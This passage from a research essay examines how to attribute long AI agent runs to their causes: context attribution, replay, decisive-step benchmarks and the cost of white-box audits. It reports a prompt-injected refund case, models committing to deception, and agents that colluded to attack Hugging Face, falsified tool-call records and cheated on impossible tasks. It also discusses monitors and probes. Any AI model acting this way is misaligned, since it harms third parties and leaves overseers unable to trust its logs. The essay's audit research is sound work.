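On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines both kinds of attention, DeltaTrace had better RISE scores than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks and better MAS scores on 12. On HotpotQA, it found all the supporting facts for 96% of the questions, compared with 58% for FlashTrace. Recall on the eight-key task was again low, at 14.6% for DeltaTrace and 10.7% for FlashTrace.

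DeltaTrace and FlashTrace use similar amounts of time and memory. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and peaked at 18.8 GB of memory, while FlashTrace with one hop took 12.2 seconds and peaked at 21.5 GB.

### Tested lengths against a million tokens

All of these tests used text much shorter than a current context window. The last column of the table gives estimates for a million-token input, in pass-equivalents per response.

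| Method | Longest inputs tested for accuracy | Estimated work at a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AT2 | about 5,000 tokens of context | under 1, after training |
| FlashTrace | 4,096 tokens | about 3 |
| DeltaTrace | about 1,024 tokens in the retrieval tasks | 6 or more |
| CAGE with leave-one-out | a few hundred words | about 40,000 |

The estimate for FlashTrace is three passes, one over the input, one for the answer and one for the reasoning. DeltaTrace needs the equivalent of six. It runs the model twice, repeats both runs to recompute the activations for the backward pass, and then does the backward pass, which counts as two. Saving the activations instead of recomputing them would take about a terabyte for the 60-layer model in the earlier examples. At ten seconds a pass, FlashTrace would take about half a minute and DeltaTrace a minute or more.

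Beyond the main tests, FlashTrace's accuracy was measured on HotpotQA contexts of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Its RISE score improved from 0.036 to 0.025 at the longer length, which Pan and colleagues take as evidence that it remains reliable on long contexts. But IFR also improved, from 0.059 to 0.040, and AttnLRP from 0.383 to 0.232, so the longer test may be easier. FlashTrace's speed advantage was small because the responses were short. At 4,096 tokens it took 9.1 seconds, compared with 12.7 for IFR and 2.6 for AttnLRP.

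How well AT2 works on much longer inputs depends on whether its coefficients still hold. Using Stream, Rosser and colleagues found that different heads stood out at different lengths, which suggests that the coefficients may not hold. Training AT2 on million-token examples would take 64,000 passes of ten seconds each, or just over a week on one machine that can run the model.

The main uncertainty with DeltaTrace is the masked run. For a trajectory, this run would contain hundreds of thousands of end-of-text markers, followed by reasoning that quotes tool results no longer in the input. DeltaTrace's scores divide up the whole difference between this off-distribution run and the real one.

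The 10% budget in the recall tests would also have to shrink. On a million-token input, it allows 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, which is too much for a person to read. An auditor who can read 1,000 tokens needs the evidence to rank in the top 0.1%, and nobody has published recall for these methods at that level.

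## Finding the decisive step in a long agent run

A customer sends a company's support agent a message with an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this case to argue that the step that does the damage is usually not the step that caused it. Here, the refund call only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

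Attribution on the finished transcript estimates which text made the refund call likely. It would probably give the highest score to the agent's own sentence announcing the refund, because the call is almost certain once that sentence is in the context. A developer who wants to prevent the next bad refund needs to know whether changing one step would have changed the outcome. The investigator can test this with a replay, which means changing that step and letting the agent choose all its later steps afresh.

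Replay also captures influence that passes through later steps. In the port-number example, deleting step 3 from the finished transcript changed almost nothing. If the investigator instead puts a different number in the configuration file and replays from step 3, the agent copies the new number into its script and its summary, and the final answer changes.

### Re-running the agent from one step

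Shah treats a run as a series of states, actions and tool results that ends in an outcome. The investigator supplies a function that scores the outcome from 0 to 1. Testing step k takes four stages:

1. Restore the state the agent was in at step k, with the same instructions, tool descriptions and message history.
2. Change something at that step.
3. Let the agent run to the end K times.
4. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the original run.

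The change can be a forced action, a different tool result, an edited history or a different model from that point on. The default is to resample the action from the same model without changing anything else, which measures how much the outcome depended on that choice.

Suppose the agent follows the instruction in the customer's message 60% of the time. The original run ended in a refund, and the re-runs come out as follows.

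| Step drawn again | Re-runs that end in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | 0.4 |
| Decide what to do | 60% | 0.4 |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup was harmless, but it has the same effect as the decision because every re-run from the lookup also re-runs the decision. Shah's point-of-commitment rule solves this by selecting the latest step with an effect clearly above zero, which here is the decision.

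If the instruction worked every time, all four rows would show 100% and no step would stand out. The investigator would then have to remove the customer's instruction from the history and replay from there. Choosing what to remove requires a guess, which context attribution could supply.

Ten re-runs per step detect only large effects. Shah puts a 95% confidence interval around each effect by resampling the results (the bootstrap). With the standard bootstrap, at least four of the ten re-runs must avoid the refund before the interval excludes zero. If redrawing a step would avoid the refund one time in five, the test detects the effect only 12% of the time.

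Long runs also produce false positives. Suppose 500 steps follow the real decision and a re-run from any of them still has a 5% chance of succeeding. Each step has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The rule would then select a step after the real decision.

Some failures need two mistakes. Shah simulated a three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing one while holding the other fixed lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance by only 0.91. Shapley values divide the 0.91 equally, giving each step 0.455. Shah's sampled estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about zero for the harmless one.

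On a real run, this calculation can require nonsensical combinations, such as keeping the recorded refund call after redrawing the step that found the order number. Shah checked the scores only on simulated runs with known answers, and the agent demonstrations used mock tools.

Replay may also fail to reproduce the original run. Hosted models can give different outputs even at temperature 0, because rounding varies with how many requests the server handles together. Shah therefore reports how often the replayed model repeats its recorded actions. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed repeats them exactly.

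### Replacing a step with a better one

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, ask whether a corrected step would have saved the run. A language model reads the failed step, the steps before it and the error, and writes three slightly edited replacements. The software substitutes each one and works out how the rest of the run would go:

score of a step = 1 if at least one replacement turns failure into success, otherwise 0

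If several replacements work, the software keeps the one that changes the fewest words. In the refund example, the decision would score 1 because the agent could have refused. The refund call would also score 1 because a corrected step could have sent the customer a refusal instead. The score therefore shows where a fix would work, which may be later than the step where the failure began.

Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%.

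| Task | Failed runs | Repaired | How they determined the new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 330 | 52% | a language model predicted it |
| Python exercises (MBPP) | 488 | 41% | they ran the code |
| Web questions (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 22% | a language model predicted it |
| Medical web questions (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 44% | a language model predicted it |

Only the Python results come from re-execution. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two web tasks and found that, excluding unclear cases, the model had judged 91% and 86% of them correctly. The prompt for writing replacements also included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate of replacements on SealQA Hard fell from 63% to 41%. An auditor asking why an agent misbehaved usually knows what the agent should not have done, but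 may not have a correct answer to supply.

The score also doesn't control for luck, which would matter for agents whose later steps vary randomly between runs. If simply re-running a failed task succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of three attempts will succeed 66% of the time, even if the replaced step was irrelevant. Redrawing the same step without correcting it, as Shah does, would provide a control.

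The language model calls for all four tasks cost about $85, or 15 cents per repair. The runs were short, with web agents limited to 10 or 15 steps.

### What 1,000 steps would take

Replaying from step k re-runs everything after it, which is half of the run on average. Testing every step of a run with T steps, K times each, therefore takes

K × T / 2 full runs

With 1,000 steps and ten replays each, that is 5,000 full runs to explain one.

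The cost grows faster than this count suggests, because an agent resends its whole history to the model at every step. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, cite an estimate that re-reading cached text makes up about 59.5% of an agent's cost. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the run ends at a million, one full run re-reads about 500 million tokens, which costs $500 at the $1 per million that OpenAI charges for cached input to GPT-6 Astra. The replays re-read 3.3 trillion tokens, which costs $3.3 million. That is as much as 6,700 full runs, because the later steps have the most history to re-read and are in nearly every replay.

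These figures leave out the environment. Liu and Li rank replay as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed, but they point out that a text log cannot restore hidden state, undo irreversible actions or return an external service to its earlier state. To replay from step 500, the investigator needs the files, databases, websites and any other agents as they were at that step. Saving a snapshot at every step would provide some of this, if the developer set it up before the run. Replaying with real tools can also repeat the harm, since ten replays of the refund decision could send several more refunds. Shah leaves tools with side effects out of scope. A mock refund tool is easy to write, but it is much harder to build a convincing mock of a company's whole network.

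Binary search can require far fewer replays than testing every step. If the chance of a bad ending only rises as the run goes on, the investigator can test the middle step, discard the half that cannot contain the turning point, and repeat. For 1,000 steps, this takes about ten tests of ten replays each, which together use roughly as much compute as 50 full runs.

### Finding the step by reading the log

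Reading the log takes far less computation. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each with a label for the decisive step. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, provided the rest of the run then went correctly. The labels are human judgements, so accuracy on the benchmark measures agreement with people, not with the results of replays.

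Shah reports a best accuracy of about 14% at picking the exact step, as do Bonagiri and colleagues, but newer systems do much better. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method identified the right step. The first two columns cover the two parts of Who&When, and the third covers coding runs that Qi and colleagues labelled.

| Method | Who&When, generated by algorithm | Who&When, built by hand | Coding runs (SWE-Bench Pro) |
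|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 9 steps | 52 steps | 120 steps |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole log | 14.8 | 6.9 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the whole log | 46.8 | 20.7 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the whole log | 46.8 | 27.6 | 17.4 |
| TrajDebug | 48.4 | 22.4 | 24.4 |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 | |

The GPT-4o and SOAP figures come from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested on half of each set, so SOAP's 34.5% is based on only 29 runs. Random guessing would be right at least 11% of the time on the nine-step runs, so the old figure of 14% was not much better than chance there.

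The best figure falls from 48% on the shortest runs to 24% on the longest, partly because long runs contain more mistakes to choose from. Qi and colleagues marked 381 errors in 50 failed runs, nearly eight per run, and only one error in each run was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331.

TrajDebug, Qi and colleagues' system, is designed to filter out harmless errors. A language model first looks for mistakes and must quote both the mistaken text and the instruction or earlier result that it contradicts. The system then groups mistakes about the same thing and checks whether the agent corrected them. It keeps those that affected the end of the run or took more than half the run to fix, and a language model chooses among them. Giving agents the diagnosis and letting them retry the task raised their success rate by 10.8% on average, which suggests that a diagnosis can be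 useful even when it misses the exact step.

People also find it difficult to identify the decisive step in long runs. Three annotators labelled each coding run, and at least two agreed on the decisive step in 92% of runs. Their agreement score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.91 on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps.

SOAP uses the internals of a model, but not those of the agent it examines. A separate open model reads the log, and the software averages its activations over each step. It compares them with the activations for a collection of other failed runs and gives a high score to steps that fit the usual patterns poorly. A mistake often leads to conspicuous trouble later, so the software also passes some of the later steps' scores back to the steps they depend on:

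final score of a step = its own score + γ × (average score of the later steps that attend to it)

The average gives more weight to the steps that attend to it most. The researchers chose the constant γ, which is between 0 and 1, using a small set of labelled runs.

In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends later steps trying to recover. Suppose the click scores 1.0 and the steps that depend on it average 1.3, while the last failed recovery attempt scores 1.4 and the steps that depend on it average 0.2. If γ is 0.5, the click's final score is 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.65 and the recovery attempt's is 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.5, so SOAP ranks the click first.

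A method like this could supply a shortlist of steps to replay. Replaying 20 suspect steps ten times each takes about 100 full runs if the steps are spread evenly, one-fiftieth as many as testing all 1,000. But the shortlist has to include the decisive step, and a reader that identifies the right step in a quarter of 120-step runs may miss it in much longer ones.

### Narrowing the search inside a model's reasoning

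Reasoning is easier to replay than actions because it changes nothing outside the model. *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Bogdan and colleagues, applied replay to single sentences. The investigator cuts the reasoning off at a sentence, lets the model finish it many times with and without that sentence, and compares the results. The sentences that change the results most are the thought anchors.

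*Thought Anchors* also includes a test that uses less compute, which masks one sentence and measures how the model's predictions change at every later token. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method, AttriCoT. It deletes one reasoning sentence at a time and scores every later sentence, so one forward pass per deletion gives a score for every pair. On school maths problems, AttriCoT was up to 15% to 30% better than the masking test, depending on the model, at predicting how the model's output changes when important sentences are missing. AttriCoT keeps the rest of the reasoning fixed, so it shows which sentences supported the recorded text, while resampling shows which ones determined the course of the reasoning.

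Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used resampling to find where a model commits to deceiving someone. They built five situations in which deception is advantageous but the model isn't told to deceive. In one, a job candidate can exaggerate a competing offer, and in another, a car seller can hide known defects. The software stores the true facts, so it can usually label a response as deceptive without a human judge.

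For the reasoning up to sentence k, they sampled 50 continuations and calculated

deception rate at k = share of the 50 continuations that end in deception

A rise of more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next marks a commitment. With 50 samples for each rate, 0.3 is about three standard errors, so chance alone rarely produces such a rise. To avoid testing every sentence, the search works as follows:

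1. Use binary search on a deceptive response to find an early point where the rate exceeds 0.5.
2. Among the points tested so far, find the neighbouring pair with the largest rise between them.
3. Test the midpoint between them, and repeat steps 2 and 3 eight times.

One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, wrote 65 sentences of reasoning on average. The search tested about 15 of them, which reduced the continuations needed from about 3,250 to 730. The reduction grows with length, and for 1,000 sentences the same procedure would test about 18 sentences and need 900 continuations instead of 50,000. If the rate rises and falls several times, however, binary search may find a later crossing and miss the first.

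Human readers mostly agreed with the results. When they saw only the reasoning before the commitment sentence, the majority expected deception in 26% of cases. Including that sentence raised the figure to 79%.

Many deceptive responses have no sentence where the deception rate rises sharply. The share with one ranged from 16% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58% for the smallest model. In the rest, the rate may have risen gradually or been high from the start, so a method that looks for one decisive step would find little.

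Merrill and Srivastava then used attribution patching to choose a set of attention heads. Patching fewer than 10% of the heads, sentence by sentence, reduced deceptive commitment, including in situations they had not used to select the heads.

Searching the text before patching suits long inputs because the search determines where to patch. In a 60-layer model, a layer-by-position sweep of one 25-token sentence takes 1,500 runs, compared with 60 million for a million-token trajectory, and the KV cache avoids recomputing everything before that sentence. The experiments used reasoning of 40 to 70 sentences, so how well the search finds the right sentence in a long agent run is still unknown. An auditor could avoid most of the environment problem by stopping each continuation at the next tool call and checking whether that call is the harmful one.

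### How auditors read real runs in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator tried to reconstruct what happened.

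Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript 12 times, each time looking for one type of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. It listed the most relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the top-rated entries and a random sample, and wrote reports. The investigators read selected passages themselves.

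Checking the results was much harder than producing them, because the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. They missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled the investigators, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Computing power was probably not the main limit, since by the last visit OpenAI allowed METR to process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass over all 1,300 transcripts would take about 16 minutes if they averaged 5 million tokens each.

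The log was not fully reliable either. Agents had looked for ways to falsify their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. The falsified calls METR found were small, obvious tests, but an early search for deception had missed them. Every log-reading method depends on an accurate record, and a replay from a falsified record recreates a situation that never existed.

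METR could not replay the agents' decisions because most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers after the incident. METR's account of why the agents cheated therefore relies on the agents' written reasoning and the order of events. For example, METR concludes that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, since an estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs could not be broken in the intended way. Giving the same model solvable tasks and comparing how often it cheated would have tested this directly.

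METR's account of its data and access also does not mention activations, gradients or weights. For a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists API access to two versions of the model, its unedited reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire, but no activations, gradients or weights. An evaluator with this kind of access can read transcripts and, if the model is still available, sample new ones, but it cannot patch the model's activations.

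## Whether audits at this length are cheap enough to support white-box optimism

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued for white-box optimism in *AI pause will likely backfire*, published in September 2023. Parents and animal trainers cannot see inside the brains they try to shape, so they rely on rewards, punishments and examples. Developers, Belrose wrote, have "full read-write access" to a neural network and can analyse and change it "at essentially no cost". The main example was training, where backpropagation calculates how to change every weight to improve any score the developer chooses. Belrose expected training to remove a secret plan to kill people, because gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well and such a plan does not improve performance.

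Belrose and Quintin Pope developed the argument later that year in *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes it at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). One quoted passage adds that developers can test an intervention in many simulated environments, resetting the model's memory between tests so that it cannot adapt.

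Eric Ho, writing for the interpretability company Goodfire in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), applied the idea to understanding models as well as training them. Ho writes that researchers have complete access to a model's weights, activations and attention patterns, that "given enough compute" they can run as many controlled interventions as they want, and that language models can take over the tedious part of the analysis. As an argument about auditing, this has three premises:

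1. Developers can read and change everything inside a model.
2. Causal methods turn this access into reliable explanations of what the model did.
3. The explanations cost little enough to cover what models do in use.

Pope would not accept this as a summary of the original argument. Replying to a critic in the comments on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), Pope wrote that white-box optimisation controls a system better than black-box optimisation does, even when the people using it have no idea how the system works. Pope added that this point has almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability.

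Long inputs weaken Pope's version much less. Training optimizes a single number, and one backward pass gives its gradient with respect to every weight. With a longer input, that pass takes more compute, but no extra passes are needed. By contrast, an auditor who wants to explain 1,000 actions must differentiate 1,000 numbers.

However, gradient descent only discourages behaviour that lowers the score. If an agent does something harmful at step 700 of a long run and still finishes the task, someone has to notice before training can penalise it, so optimisation depends on some auditing too. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and systems with cyber exploits and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Gradient descent trained all of these systems, which counts against Belrose's expectation that training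 would reliably remove hidden misbehaviour. It doesn't refute Pope's claim, which compares white-box training with black-box alternatives.

### From access to explanation

In the *Quick takes*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them, and that interpretability research is too slow to close the gap in time. Byrnes tried to state what both sides should accept. Anyone who trains a language model can view every weight and activation, but a satisfying intuitive explanation of why it wrote "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work, whereas aeroplane designers can usually explain fairly quickly why a plane tends to pitch left in thin air.

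Activation patching partly answers the apple question within minutes by showing which activations the choice between the two words depends on. It doesn't show what those activations represent or why training produced them. A company can do without this information if it only wants to know which email led its agent to pay a refund. To know whether the agent would pay a similar refund next month, it needs something closer to the explanation Byrnes has in mind.

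Soares also objected that people who study a model's workings will learn how to make it more capable before they learn how to align it. This applies less to audits, because learning which email caused a refund gives few hints about better architectures. Soares further argued that first scientific theories often fail in new conditions, and that a theory of AI cognition would be properly tested only when a model had a real chance to subvert human control. This objection applies fully to the methods described earlier, since researchers have validated them mostly on short texts and on models with no known reason to hide what they were doing.

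The disagreement was still open in October 2026. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on a 26,000-word post by Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who argues that networks are far more legible than researchers had believed. For example, he now says that one neuron in an early image classifier responds to both cars and cats because both contain a V shape. The neuron had looked like a hopeless mixture of concepts. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. If Cammarata is right, the results of patching a neuron will be easier to interpret, but the number of patches will stay the same.

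Architecture may affect that number. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia models, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, in which several heads share them. Venkatesh switched off heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to remove 80% of the model's performance on a task. A small count means that the task depends mostly on a few heads.

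| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Factual recall | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |

The Qwen counts hardly change with model size, so Venkatesh concludes that architecture matters more than scale for locating circuits. Most large deployed models share keys and values to save memory, so they might be easier to analyse than people assume. The same Qwen heads mattered for easy and hard facts, while the important Pythia heads changed. A monitor built on a stable circuit should behave more predictably.

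In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one key-value head serves six of the layer's twelve query heads, so a single ablation can remove half of a layer's attention. On factual recall, the critical head in the two larger Qwen models is in the first layer. Removing that much early attention may stop the model from reading the prompt at all, in which case the low count would be weak evidence of where the model handles facts. Testing the same ablation on an unrelated task would help check this. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and tokeniser, and that deception might behave differently from these simple tasks.

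Even if a circuit were concentrated in a single known head, patching that head one position at a time across a million-token input would still take a million runs.

### A budget for one trajectory

The cost premise is easier to test with numbers. Take a trajectory of a million tokens and 1,000 steps. Each step has an action (the agent's reasoning and tool call) and a tool result. Each of these is 500 tokens long and counts as one source, which makes 2,000 sources. For every action, the auditor wants to know which earlier sources led to it. The estimates assume that:

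- compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens
- a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes
- the transcript stays fixed, so no tool has to run again

On average, half of the trajectory comes before an action. Gradient attribution takes one forward and one backward pass over that half. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, attributing one action takes as much compute as 3 × ½ = 1.5 forward passes over the full trajectory, and attributing 1,000 actions takes as much as 1,500.

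In exact leave-one-out, an action a fraction x of the way through the trajectory has 2,000x sources before it. The KV cache covers everything before the deleted source, so each deletion requires recomputing x/2 of the trajectory on average. The action therefore takes 2,000x × x/2 = 1,000x² pass-equivalents. The average of x² over the run is one third, so an action takes about 333 pass-equivalents on average, and all 1,000 actions take about 330,000.

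Nearly all of that work is repetition. Once source 50 is deleted, one run over the rest of the transcript gives the new probability of every later token, and so of every later action. AttriCoT uses the same shortcut for sentences of reasoning. Each run covers half the transcript on average, so deleting each source once takes 2,000 × ½ = 1,000 pass-equivalents and gives the leave-one-out effect of every source on every later action. The results match those of the 330,000-pass version because a token's probability never depends on the text after it.

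Sharing saves less with gradients, because all the actions can use the same forward pass but each needs its own backward pass. The total falls only from 1,500 to about 1,000.

| Method, applied to all 1,000 actions | Pass-equivalents | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights with learned coefficients (AT2) | about 2 | 64,000 training passes for each model |
| 64 runs, each with a random half of the sources | 32 | assumes that few sources matter |
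| Exact leave-one-out, one run per source | 1,000 | misses repeated facts |
| Gradient attribution, shared forward pass | 1,000 | saturated attention |
| Gradient attribution, nothing shared | 1,500 | saturated attention |
| Exact leave-one-out, nothing shared | 330,000 | misses repeated facts |
| Removing every pair of sources | 1.3 million | misses facts with three or more copies |
| Exact patch at every layer and position | 30 million | needs a matching contrast run |

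With full attention, most of these figures would change by a third or less. In the second row, the auditor can score an action only in the runs that keep it, about 32 of the 64.

Exact leave-one-out takes surprisingly little compute, but it measures only direct influence on a fixed transcript. In the port-number example, deleting either the configuration file or the agent's notes has little effect on the script, because the other still contains the number. Linking the scores into a graph does not help, because the link from the notes to the script is already missing. Removing sources in pairs would reveal that link, but it takes 1,300 times as much compute, and by step 40 there are more than two copies of the number, so removing a pair would leave at least one.

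### What the budget costs in money

Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens a second with the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on eight GPUs. At that speed, a pass over a million tokens takes 71 seconds and costs about $0.48, assuming each GPU rents for $3 an hour.

Gradient attribution of every action, with nothing shared, takes 30 hours and costs about $710. Leave-one-out takes 20 hours and costs about $480 with sharing, but takes nine months and costs $159,000 without it. The real figures are probably higher because attention takes more time per token on a million-token input than on ordinary documents.

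A few hundred dollars is a small sum for a company investigating a serious incident, but the cost adds up quickly when the incident is large. Suppose the 1,300 transcripts that METR examined after the attack on Hugging Face averaged 5 million tokens, with steps of the same size as above. Each transcript would have 10,000 sources and need 5,000 passes of 5 million tokens, at a cost of about $12,000. The whole set would cost about $15 million, compared with the $400,000 that METR's AI readers cost.

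### Why cheaper tokens do not settle the matter

A developer deciding whether to audit every run will compare the cost of the audits with the cost of the runs, and cheaper tokens reduce both. Willison records that in August 2025 Anthropic charged twice as much per input token for Claude Sonnet 4 prompts above 200,000 tokens, and that by March 2026 it had dropped the long-context premium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Removing a twofold premium halves the price of a long run's input, both in the original run and when an audit processes it again.

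At list prices, auditing every action in an agent's run with gradient attribution costs 30 times as much as the agent's own re-reading, whatever the length of the run. For each action, the agent re-reads everything before it from the cache, for which OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens on GPT-6 Astra. Gradient attribution of the same action takes three times the compute of a fresh read of that text. Fresh input costs $10 per million tokens, so attribution costs $30 per million. A run with $500 of re-reading therefore needs a $15,000 audit. If all prices fall tenfold, the re-reading will cost $50 and the audit $1,500.

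The ratio of audit cost to run cost is worse for a developer that pays for the computation itself. With a KV cache, the model processes each token once. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, as in Sonnet 4's prices, a run that is half written and half read costs about as much as 3 passes. The 1,500-pass audit then costs 500 times as much as the run. The ratio also grows with length. A run of 10 million tokens still costs 3 passes over its own length, but it has 10,000 actions to explain, so the audit takes 15,000 passes and costs 5,000 times as much as the run.

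Runs are getting longer. Willison quotes Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's NotebookLM, saying its context window held about 1,500 words in the summer of 2022 and up to 1.5 million by November 2024. Developers are also running more agents, such as the roughly 1,200 on OpenAI's message board. If developers use their savings on tokens to pay for more and longer runs, their total audit bill won't fall.

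The price of tokens still affects which individual decisions are worth auditing. Spending $710 to explain a $100,000 payment is worthwhile, and a lower price makes audits of smaller payments worthwhile too. To audit everything, though, developers need methods that use less compute relative to the run. Sharing passes between actions, using AT2, and using a small proxy model all lower this ratio, but an audit of a proxy describes a different model from the one that acted.

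### Auditing a sample, or only the suspicious runs

Developers can audit a sample of their runs. Suppose a company has a million runs, 100 of which contain a seriously harmful action, and budgets 10% of the cost of the runs for audits. If an audit costs 30 times as much as a run, the company can audit one run in 300. A random sample of that size has about a 28% chance of including at least one harmful run. For a 95% chance, the company would have to audit 3% of its runs, which would cost almost 90% as much as the runs.

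Random samples work much better for common problems than for rare ones. If 1% of runs are harmful, auditing 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful run. Sampling can therefore show that a model does not often misbehave, which is useful to know before a release. But it gives little protection against an action that occurs once in 10,000 runs and does great damage.

A monitor can help by choosing which runs to audit. Suppose it catches 90 of the 100 harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The company has about 10,000 runs to audit, and auditing them in full still costs about 30% as much as all the runs together. If the monitor also identifies ten suspicious actions in each flagged run, the auditor can explain those instead of all 1,000, and the cost falls to 0.3%.

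Such a monitor could itself use white-box access. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team now works on techniques that inspect activations directly, because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

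A linear probe computes a warning score as a weighted sum of an activation's entries, using fixed weights. In a model of width 4,096, this takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with about 400 million additions and multiplications for one layer of the model. A probe can therefore score every token of every run. This use of white-box access comes closest to Belrose's "essentially no cost".

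A probe finds only the kinds of activity represented in its training examples, and its warning does not explain what caused the behaviour. The 10 harmful runs that the monitor missed would tend to be those least like known cases, and would probably include a sophisticated attack or a new form of deception. A company could also audit a small random sample of unflagged runs, but based on the earlier figures, such a sample would rarely include a harmful one.

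Narrowing an audit can also make it less reliable, depending on what the auditor leaves out. Explaining only ten consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, takes about 15 pass-equivalents and costs about $7, and each explanation still considers everything the agent had read. Limiting the search to the last 50,000 tokens before each action would save even more, but it would miss an instruction that the agent read early and acted on much later. Using an AI model to pick out suspicious steps from the log can also miss important ones, since such models find the decisive step in only about a quarter of runs with 120 steps.

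### The people who read the results

Audits take human time as well as compute. Anthropic said in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits its tracing method revealed, even for prompts of a few dozen words. At three hours each, auditing 1,000 actions would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work.

Context attribution is easier to read because it gives a ranked list of passages. If a person could check each list in five minutes, checking 1,000 actions would take 83 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $8,300, more than ten times the $710 for the gradients, so free computation would barely lower the total cost.

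In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. Anthropic was working to automate the search. Ho expects AI agents to do this work and reports promising results at Goodfire. The agents' findings would then be difficult to check. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts, the model produced more than a thousand pages, some of which were wrong. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety.

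Causal methods can check some of this automatically. An AI analyst could name the source that led to each action and predict how much the action's probability would fall without it. Software would then delete the source and measure the actual fall. Checking each action once takes at most 1,000 half-length passes, or about $240, and people would need to read only the cases where the prediction failed. But a correct explanation could fail the check if the deleted fact also appears elsewhere in the input. The check also can't test claims about motive, such as METR's conclusion that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat, so someone would still have to design experiments for those.

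Interpretability researchers have become more selective about what they try to explain. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda and Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research discuss the field's move from seeking perfect understanding to solving practical problems, and its waning enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, which split activations into recognisable concepts. Nanda had already taken this practical approach when he proposed using attribution patching as a first filter.

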